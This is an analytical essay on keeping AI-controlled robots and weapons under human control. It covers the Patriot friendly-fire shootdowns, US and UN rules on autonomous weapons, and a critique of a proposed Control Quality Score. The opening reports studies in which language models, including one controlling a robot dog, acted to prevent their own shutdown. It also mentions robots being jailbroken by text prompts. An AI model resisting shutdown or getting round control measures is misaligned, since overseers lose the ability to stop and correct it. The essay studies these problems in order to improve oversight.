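The language model in the top layer can also prevent a stop from taking effect. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so these trials can't show whether the behaviour is rarer on a real robot.

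Researchers disagree about whether such results reflect a real tendency to resist shutdown or just unclear instructions. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines an earlier Palisade experiment in which a model working through maths problems learns that it will be shut down before it can finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This figure exaggerates its resistance because the team counted any other action as non-compliance, even an attempt to save its results first. When the instructions warned the model that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs. When they also said that shutdown took priority over the task and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000, even if it had been told that a newer model would replace it. The team concludes that the model had been unsure which instruction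 took priority.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but disputes the much stronger conclusion that future systems are likely to resist even when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The most comprehensive study he discusses, by Schlatter and colleagues, tested 13 models on the same kind of maths task. Thorstad objects that nothing harmful was at stake, that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion, and that clearer instructions can remove the behaviour. He also notes that the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4. Three models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs at first, but after an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate was 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. The most forceful wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

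A commenter on the DeepMind post, who takes the results as a warning, argues that a system can finish almost any task more easily if it keeps running, and that the models act on this reasoning unless an explicit instruction outweighs it. The commenter adds that an instruction about shutdown wouldn't prevent other unwanted actions that follow from the same reasoning, and expects this reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the models' effort to finish the current task is enough to explain the results, which neither rule out a more general drive for self-preservation nor provide evidence of one.

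Thorstad's objections seem sound for the catastrophic case. The cause of the resistance matters less to someone standing next to a robot, because a person who shouts "stop" won't also explain how to comply or say that the command takes priority over all other instructions. Developers would have to build that priority in and test it. The DeepMind team itself regards accidents caused by ambiguous instructions as a legitimate concern. In *DeRail*'s simulations, the arm kept moving without any reasoning about shutdown.

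### Safety layers that don't depend on the model

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues that a robot's safety shouldn't depend on its AI model being right. He and his colleagues had jailbroken a range of robots using only text prompts. He calls for zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and for a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails.

Some research robots already have protection of this kind. The software built by Leet and colleagues has a series of "guards" that can limit or reject any action, much like the safety layer in the Shanghai team's design. Leet and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a system based on GPT-6 Astra, tested without adequate protection, damaged the hardware and the researchers had to stop testing. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter inside the control loop of a remotely operated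 Unitree G1. The filter takes into account which of two neighbouring switches is the target, but it would not be able to detect whether the operator had chosen the right one.

A safety layer's independence depends on what it shares with the model. In *LEASH* (2026), a safety layer for robots run by language models, the planner and three separate gates all use the same safety policy, so a mistake in that policy could pass through all of them. A certified scanner can enforce a protective zone without the AI model, but a zone that relies on the model's perception of the room fails when the model doesn't detect someone.

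Even a fully independent layer can't judge an action's consequences. Barez's example is a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a limit on speed, force or position would allow both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, states more generally that the command alone isn't enough to judge whether an action is acceptable, because the action's consequences depend on the situation.

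A stricter limit could keep the kettle at least half a metre from any person. That would protect the child's hand, but it would prevent the robot from filling a mug that someone is holding, and the layer would need a way to detect that the water was hot. Stopping the arm may also be unsafe, because a kettle held at a tilt keeps pouring. The robot would have to tilt it back, and a layer that measures only speed, force and position can't determine that this is necessary.

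## Weapons: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the rules on human judgment

Limiting a weapon's speed or force doesn't help it distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft. Armed forces leave that judgment to people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews had the authority to refuse a launch, yet their Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft 11 days apart, killing three airmen.

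Patriot is an air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and a wrong identification is more likely.

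### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

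The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that the Patriot's computer recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado met both criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew lacked several pieces of information that could have helped them correct the mistake.

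| What the crew lacked | Why |
|---|---|
| A reply to the encrypted IFF query | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its own crew didn't know about |
| A reply to the unencrypted query | The battery hadn't loaded the codes that all coalition aircraft used |
| A view of the wider airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
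| Criteria specific to Iraq's missiles | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world |

The crew had about one minute to decide, compared with the ten seconds UN Regulation 157 gives a driver before the car may begin to stop itself. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile.

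US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the wrong identification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. Its account is more useful for judging human control because it explains why the crew had so little to base a decision on in the minute it had to think.

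### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. Hawley writes that the batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the expected position, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

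Central Command's summary differs from this account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the centre then ordered two launches. Each identification made the others seem more credible. If the same interference affected both radars, their agreement was weak evidence that the aircraft was a missile, just as agreement between two remote assistants is weak evidence when both look at the same poor image.

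The two accounts can't both be right about the order. Hawley wrote 14 years later, but he had discussed the case with the officer who led the Army's inquiry. He also explains how the launch happened, while the summary doesn't explain how anyone mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. If Hawley is right, the director had a working control and used it in time, but it did something he didn't intend. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

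According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley also thinks the reprimand was undeserved, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. The board considered this method suitable for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

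Trust in the Patriot was hard to calibrate because mistakes were rare among flights but common among engagements. The system made two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, so a crew member who had watched thousands of flights pass without a false alarm had good reason to trust it. But there were only nine real missiles to engage, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements.

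Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss something because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, participants without a monitoring aid responded to 97% of certain events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. Participants with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when these contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

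Those participants were students, and soldiers may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians. However, only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and no lives depended on their answers. The comparison also does not show how often cadets would approve a wrong launch.

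Experience with AI doesn't reduce the bias steadily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

Hawley reports that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews, and that success in drills became the measure of readiness. A crew could pass a drill by carrying out the right steps in order, without having to question whether the display was right. He concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat system, likewise finds that doctrine and training can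 build automation bias into an organization.

### The US standard

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and a person doesn't have to control each shot. The US government has explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

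The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The definition includes weapons that an operator can monitor and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, though it may steer itself to them.

Its testing requirements are more specific than its general standard. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface readily. If the system's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again.

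Weapons covered by the directive's special review need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Two of the officials are the same at both stages. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

The directive's current version dates from January 2023 and was still in force in spring 2026. No later revision appears to have been published. The department must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

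These rules might not have prevented the shootdowns. A realistic test with dense friendly traffic and a battery cut off from headquarters could have exposed the danger, but Hawley says that operational tests before the war did produce similar incidents and the Army didn't act on them. Patriot was also already required to have "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, decision makers considered this requirement met if there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

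### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want a stronger standard, usually called "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, and on the situations in which it may be used. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

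The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility on which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The theory gives two conditions when applied to a machine together with its users and designers.

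The first, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons. If the presence of civilians is a reason not to attack, the system should not attack when they are present. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

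Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon. On this account, a weapon with no operator could in principle be under meaningful human control, and requiring an operator to press a button before the weapon fires would not guarantee such control.

Both conditions failed in 2003. The Tornado was friendly, which was a decisive reason not to fire, but its transponder was broken and the battery's codes were missing, so that fact could not affect the launch. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the person whose order caused the launch didn't understand at that moment what the order would do. The engineers understood the automatic mode but weren't there, and commanders had changed how crews used it only days before.

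The account doesn't specify how much responsiveness is enough, and nobody can test every reason that might matter in a war. But testers can change one fact that should matter and see whether the outcome changes. For example, they could replay the Tornado's track to a Patriot crew with and without a list of the night's returning flights. To test tracing, an examiner could ask a tactical director what will happen if the launchers return to ready, since a wrong answer would reveal the problem before anyone fires.

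### Which parts can be measured

Several parts of these standards lend themselves to measurement, even though the standards as a whole don't.

| Part of control | What to measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Permitted categories and the error rate for each | New objects and deliberate disguise |
| Area and duration | Square kilometres and minutes of operation | Who enters the area in that time |
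| Veto | Seconds from the first warning to the last chance to abort | Whether the operator has grounds to object |
| Communication | Share of the attack during which commands arrive, and their delay | Whether the images show what matters |
| Training | Share of staged false alarms that crews reject | How crews react when they fear for their lives |

Limits on area and duration determine how many chances a weapon has to make a mistake. Suppose a drone searches for military vehicles on a road that 20 civilian vehicles use every hour, and it wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000. The chance of at least one wrong attack is about 2% over one hour and about 38% over 24 hours, when 480 civilian vehicles pass. A commander can reduce the risk by tightening these limits, without improving the software. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is known, but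 an enemy who disguises military vehicles as civilian ones will change that rate.

The time available for a veto is easier to measure but also easier to misinterpret. The crew had a minute in the Tornado case, which seems generous, but they lacked most of what they needed to use it well. A longer countdown would have helped only if the aircraft's flight path had changed or someone had called with better information.

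Exercises in which some threats are false, and crews don't know which, should replace the drills that Hawley criticizes. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Evaluators could measure how much the new training helped by counting the staged false alarms that crews reject. The exercises would also need to include real threats, because otherwise a crew that rejected everything would score perfectly. One recent proposal would combine several such measures into a real-time score for military AI agents.

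### When a drone loses its link

Small attack drones need a radio link for the operator to see through the camera and steer. Jamming or terrain often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres before the target, when the drone is flying low. Autonomous terminal guidance is meant to get the drone through this stretch. The operator marks a target on the screen, and onboard software tracks it from one camera image to the next and steers the drone into it, with or without a link.

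The operator controls the drone remotely until marking the target. Once the link is lost, nobody can abort the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for someone to walk nearly 30 metres and into its path. In the time condition, the time to transmit a command is then infinite, so a faster operator or a better display would not help.

The same is true of an artillery shell and many guided missiles, which armies have used for decades. A drone that pursues only the target a person has marked could still count as semi-autonomous under the US directive. The change is greater if the software loses that target behind smoke or a tree and is allowed to pick another that looks similar. The machine has then selected a target itself, although an observer may not be able to tell the two attacks apart.

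A car that loses its link can be designed to stop, and a drone can similarly be designed to break off its attack. In war, however, the enemy often causes the loss of contact. If every drone broke off its attack when it lost contact, an enemy could stop the whole fleet by jamming it. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let the drone continue, while the risk to bystanders is a reason to stop it. A possible compromise is to let the drone continue only towards the marked target, for a few seconds and within a small area, and otherwise make it dive into empty ground.

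Evidence from Ukraine suggests that the military advantage is large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures are for wartime use and don't come from a controlled trial. They also measure only hits, so an accurate strike on the wrong van would count as a success unless somebody checked what the drone had hit.

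There is less evidence of drones choosing their own targets. According to activists cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have used drones capable of striking independently in a few instances, but not yet widely. Public footage can't settle the question because it rarely shows whether a person or software steered the drone's final approach.

### The talks in Geneva

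States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A group of government experts drafted elements of a possible instrument from 2024 to 2026. Its chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

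The experts' draft of March 2026 described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The human role was harder to agree on. One compromise phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that allows neither such judgement and control nor meaningful human control. The US opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations rejected as too weak.

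The difference in wording matters when nobody can intervene after launch. A commander could still show good faith and care by studying the weapon's test results beforehand, but "control" suggests a continuing ability to change what the weapon does, which is impossible with a drone that has no communications link. Earlier drafts also addressed the supervisor's weaknesses. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 text that calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias.

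The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

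Russia obstructed tighter limits on autonomous weapons by drawing out the UN talks, and the US also didn't support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names Israel as a third opponent.

Estimates of support vary with the question. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. About 100 favoured binding rules at the conference. The ICRC cites 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Under a consensus rule, even the support of 163 states matters little if the main producers of these weapons are not among them.

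### One standard for all weapons

The US argues for flexibility because weapons differ too much for a single rule. A ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and almost anything flying straight at it is a threat. A drone circling over a town for an hour leaves time to consult an operator, and most of what is below it is civilian. A fixed minimum of 30 seconds for a veto would leave the ship unable to defend itself against such an attack but add little protection for the town.

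The argument against flexibility is that almost anything can satisfy an undefined standard, as happened with Patriot's "positive human control". The two positions are closer than they seem. A treaty could require every state to specify the permitted targets, area, duration, veto time and behaviour after a lost link for each weapon, and set different limits for ship defences and for drones over towns. It could also ban some uses outright, as the ICRC proposes. Agreeing on numbers would be difficult, but negotiators would be arguing about something testable.

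### Whether approval makes a weapon more accurate

Requiring human approval helps only if rejecting harmful launches prevents more harm than rejecting necessary ones causes. Suppose operators catch half of all false alarms but also refuse to fire at one real missile in ten. With the nine real missiles and two false alarms of 2003, they would save one aircraft and let about one missile through. In an attack by 200 missiles with the same two false alarms, they would still save one aircraft but let 20 missiles through. Approval therefore makes more sense when there are many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board reached roughly the same conclusion when it recommended more operator control.

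Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack calls for a high level of automation because operators couldn't keep up. Too much caution also created a risk in 2003. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took over the authority to approve every Patriot launch, and getting approval often took too long for defense against ballistic missiles. No more missiles came, so the slower process was never tested in an attack.

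People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which helps the US military find targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed over 2,000 support staff. If the 20 handle as many targets as that cell did, each person deals with 100 times as many, and approval may become a formality unless the software also makes checking much faster.

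### Whether anyone could check

A Patriot battery uses the same radar, launchers and missiles in semi-automatic mode as in automatic mode. An inspector who counted equipment couldn't tell which mode the crew would use in a war, and the crew could switch modes in moments. The same applies to a drone whose software can wait for approval or continue without it. Physical limits are easier to check, since a drone with a 20-minute battery can't search all day whatever its software does.

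If each weapon recorded its mode, the target the operator marked, the last command it received and the images it used, investigators could later establish whether a person had selected the target. But a drone destroys itself when it strikes, so it would have to transmit the record before the link breaks. Armies would also be reluctant to share logs that reveal how their weapons recognize targets.

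Checks within a country are more realistic than checks between countries. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for certifying weapons before the government awards a contract, because a weapon's design largely fixes the conditions for oversight by the time it is in service. The Patriot case supports this only in part. The Army changed its operating rules and training after 2003, but it was still working around an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to intervene. US law also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Members of Congress can compare those reports with test results, which a rival government can't do.

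## The Control Quality Score: a proposal to measure human control in one number

Test results and reports to Congress describe a weapon before or after a mission. Control can also weaken during the mission, for instance when an AI agent acts on false data or its operator loses track of its plans. In March 2026 Subramanyam Sahoo proposed measuring control during the mission with a Control Quality Score, from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The score is for military AI agents that interpret orders, make plans and use tools with little supervision, alone or in swarms.

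Sahoo objects to treating human control as something a system either has or lacks. In one hypothetical case, an agent carries out 95% of a correction in a test before deployment, but only 40% after hours of working with contaminated data. A certificate issued before the mission wouldn't reveal the decline. Sahoo wants commanders to ask how good their control currently is and whether that is enough for the situation, rather than whether a weapon is under meaningful human control.

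### The six components

Each component runs from 0 to 1 and has its own threshold, below which the commander gets an alert.

| Component | What it measures | Formula | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Whether the agent understands instructions as the operator meant them | 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning | Below 0.7 |
| Correction | How much of a requested change the agent makes | (actual change / intended change) / target, at most 1 | Below 0.6 |
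| Beliefs | How far the agent's confidence differs from the operator's | 1 − largest gap / largest permitted gap, at least 0 | Below 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | How much of the budget for irreversible steps is left | 1 − amount used / budget | Below 0.3 |
| Freshness | How recently the operator confirmed the agent's state | 1 − time since then / longest permitted time, at least 0 | Below 0.5 |
| Swarm | How many agents still respond and follow orders | agents that do both / all agents | Below 0.7 |

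To measure interpretation, a panel of military operators writes down what each instruction should mean, and a red team tries to mislead the agent with false intelligence or faked sensor data. Evaluators then rate how far the meaning the agent acted on is from the intended one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If the distances for three instructions are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.2 and the interpretation component of the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

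The correction component starts from the correction impact ratio. If an operator tells a drone to move its search area by 10 km and the drone moves it by 4 km, the ratio is 0.4. In tests before deployment, large corrections such as calling off a mission need a ratio of at least 0.9, and moderate ones at least 0.6.

For beliefs, only the largest disagreement counts. If the agent is 90% confident that a truck is hostile and the operator is 30% confident, the gap is 0.6, however well they agree about everything else.

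Under the irreversibility budget, every action has a value from 0 (reading a database) to 1 (authorizing the release of a weapon). The agent adds up these values as it acts, and must stop and ask for new authorization when the total reaches the commander's budget. A swarm also has a joint budget, because small steps by many agents can add up to something large.

To keep the operator up to date, the agent regularly summarizes its beliefs, commitments and plans, and the operator confirms or corrects the summary. The swarm component uses control probes, which are small, harmless commands that look like ordinary orders, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. An agent counts as under control if it responds correctly to the latest probe and its behaviour fits its last confirmed orders.

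### Why the lowest component counts

The Control Quality Score is the minimum of the six components. Sahoo reasons that control is only as strong as its weakest part, since an agent that understands every order is no safer if it carries out none of them. If five components are at 0.95 and the sixth is at 0.10, the average is 0.81, which would count as normal, but the score is 0.10, which would end the mission.

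| Score | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more check-ins and probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only, and check in before each new sequence |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Hold position and protect itself; anything else needs explicit approval |
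| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

If the score falls below 0.4, separate software removes the agent's access to tools, because the agent might reason its way around an instruction to hold back. Any score below 0.6 also requires a review after the incident.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) instead proposes measuring a state's control over a software weapon as a weighted sum of five parts: the state's understanding of the weapon, its ability to predict the weapon's behavior, its ability to override the weapon, the time it has to intervene, and its ability to audit the weapon afterwards. The ability to override has the largest weight, 0.30, although the paper cites no published basis for the exact weights. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a weapon that nobody can override could still score 0.70, whereas it would score zero under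 Sahoo's rule.

Taking the minimum of the scores requires no weights, but the scores must be on comparable scales. If a freshness of 0.5 is not as worrying as an interpretation score of 0.5, the rule will restrict agents for the wrong reasons.

### The eight-drone example

Sahoo illustrates the score with a swarm of eight drones. The score starts at 0.92, falls to 0.58 when things go wrong, and recovers to 0.86, so the swarm goes from normal operations to restricted autonomy and back. The scenario and its numbers are invented, with no real drones or operators, so the example explains how the score should work but isn't evidence that it does.

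It also calculates the correction component inconsistently. When one drone carries out only 40% of a correction, the formula divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6, giving a component of 0.67. The commander gets no alert because alerts fire only below 0.6. At the start and after the recovery, however, the component equals the raw ratio, which implies a target of 1. With that target, the 40% correction would lower both the component and the whole score to 0.40.

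Both 0.58 and 0.40 fall under restricted autonomy, but 0.40 is the lowest score in that band. If the drone had carried out 39% of the correction, the rules would have suspended all offensive actions.

| Share of correction carried out | Target 0.6 | Target 0.9 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

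With a target of 0.6, a drone that carries out only half of every correction stays in normal operations, and the alert fires only when it carries out less than 36%. The target is also the pass mark for moderate corrections before deployment, so a drone that carried out 40% would fail that test but wouldn't trigger an alert in flight. Dividing by the pass mark gives a barely acceptable result a perfect score, and the alert threshold then allows a further drop of 40%.

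The simplest fix would be to show commanders the raw ratio and set one threshold for it. Somebody would still have to justify that threshold with evidence about what happens when a drone carries out only part of a correction. Some corrections may be useless unless the drone carries them out in full, because a drone that carries out 90% of an order to abort an attack may still hit the target.

### Thresholds that don't fit together

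The alerts and the bands also conflict in other components. Once an agent has used more than 40% of its irreversibility budget, that component falls below 0.6. The agent may then take only reversible actions, so it can't use the rest of the budget without the commander's help. A commander who wants to allow 10 units of irreversible action would have to set a budget of 25. The low-budget alert comes when 70% has been used, which the agent can reach only if a single step uses at least 30% of the budget.

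Freshness has a similar problem. If the longest permitted time without confirmation is 30 minutes, closer monitoring begins after 6 minutes and restricted autonomy after 12, but the alert doesn't come until 15. The agent goes into its safe state after 24 minutes, even if nothing else is wrong.

Taking the minimum across components also doesn't prevent averages from hiding failures within one. If one of the eight drones stops responding, the swarm component is 7/8, or 0.875, and the swarm stays in normal operations. If that drone is carrying a weapon, it matters little that the other seven still respond. In a swarm of 100, 19 drones could be out of control before the level changed. Another component might detect the problem, for instance if the operator sends a lost drone a correction and it doesn't react. Interpretation is an average too, so an agent that misunderstands an order to abort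 but gets 19 other instructions right scores 0.95.

### What the score gets right

The correction impact ratio measures whether a machine behaved differently after a person intervened, whereas disengagement counts and takeover times mostly record that the person intervened. The simulated robot arms that kept moving after being told to remain still would rightly score badly on this measure.

When an operator approves actions one at a time, each can look minor even if the series leads to a result nobody would have approved. The irreversibility budget addresses this by keeping a running total, which gives the operator a reason to stop and review the series as a whole.

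The interpretation test could have exposed the danger behind the F/A-18 shootdown, as Hawley describes it. If a panel had tested, in both of Patriot's modes, the order to bring launchers to ready, it would have recorded a large distance between what the tactical director meant and what the system did in automatic mode. But the live score requires a current value for interpretation, and nobody has time during a mission to write down the exact meaning of every order. Sahoo's test covers only the instructions the panel thought of beforehand.

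Probes are a good idea because they can check, without waiting for an emergency, whether an agent still responds. But they have to be harmless, so they can't show whether the agent would abandon an attack halfway through, and its obedience to small requests is weak evidence that it would obey large ones.

### Agreement can be a warning sign

The belief component is high whenever the operator and the agent agree, even if both are wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed their computer's wrong classification, so the gap between the crew's confidence and the computer's would have been small and the component high. An operator with automation bias, who adopts the agent's confidence, would keep the component at its maximum of 1 throughout the mission, which would raise the score even though the operator was contributing little oversight.

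*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, avoids this by giving credit for oversight only after testing it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The test measures whether reviewers detect the errors, how often they intervene wrongly, and how quickly they escalate problems. If a reviewer can't block or reverse the action, the claim of oversight fails outright. For claims with serious consequences, developers can't rely on their own measurements of oversight.

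*R-BED* also differs in reporting eight measures of an agent's behaviour separately, each with its own statistical bound, rather than combining them into a single number. Readers have more to take in, but they can see at once which measure is poor and how much evidence supports it.

None of Sahoo's components compares the speed of an intervention with the time to harm. The correction impact ratio has no deadline, so a drone that turns away after 20 seconds gets the same result as one that turns away after one second. The ratio also doesn't account for direction, because Sahoo defines the actual change as a distance. If an operator tells a drone to turn 30 degrees left and it turns 30 degrees right, it still gets a ratio of 1. Measuring how far the drone is from where it should be at a set deadline would correct both errors.

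### Missing scales and extra work

Sahoo names three main limitations: the components need calibration with real data, the operators' added workload needs study, and an opponent could manipulate the score. Other limitations concern the design of the semantic distance, the lack of a standard way to measure changes in behaviour, and the use of the score in large formations. Sahoo also states that the framework can't guarantee control under all conditions.

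The semantic distance is particularly difficult to score. Two officers could reasonably disagree about whether "watch the bridge" and "watch the traffic on the bridge" are 0.1 or 0.4 apart. A language model would decide faster, but not necessarily more consistently. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, cite research in which such models changed their verdicts when someone reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. They also cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could greatly increase the models' false positives. This matters because Sahoo's evaluators may use an agent's reasoning to work out how it understood an order.

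Irreversibility has no agreed scale either, and adding up the values assumes that they are interchangeable. Ten actions rated 0.1 use as much of the budget as one weapon release, which may be far too strict or far too lenient. *R-BED* sorts actions into classes, separating those that can be reversed only with effort or compensation from those that can't be reversed at all, and requires a person to approve any action at or above a set class. Classes are cruder than a numerical scale, but they don't require anyone to decide how many small losses equal a death.

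The workload could undermine the control that the score is meant to measure. To keep eight drones in normal operations under the 30-minute limit above, an operator would have to confirm each drone's state at least every six minutes. If reading and checking a summary takes 20 seconds, the confirmations would take 160 of every 360 seconds, or 44% of the operator's time. Stating a level of confidence for every key assessment would take more time. The operator may start confirming summaries without reading them, which would raise the freshness component even as the operator's understanding declined.

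### Provoking a low score

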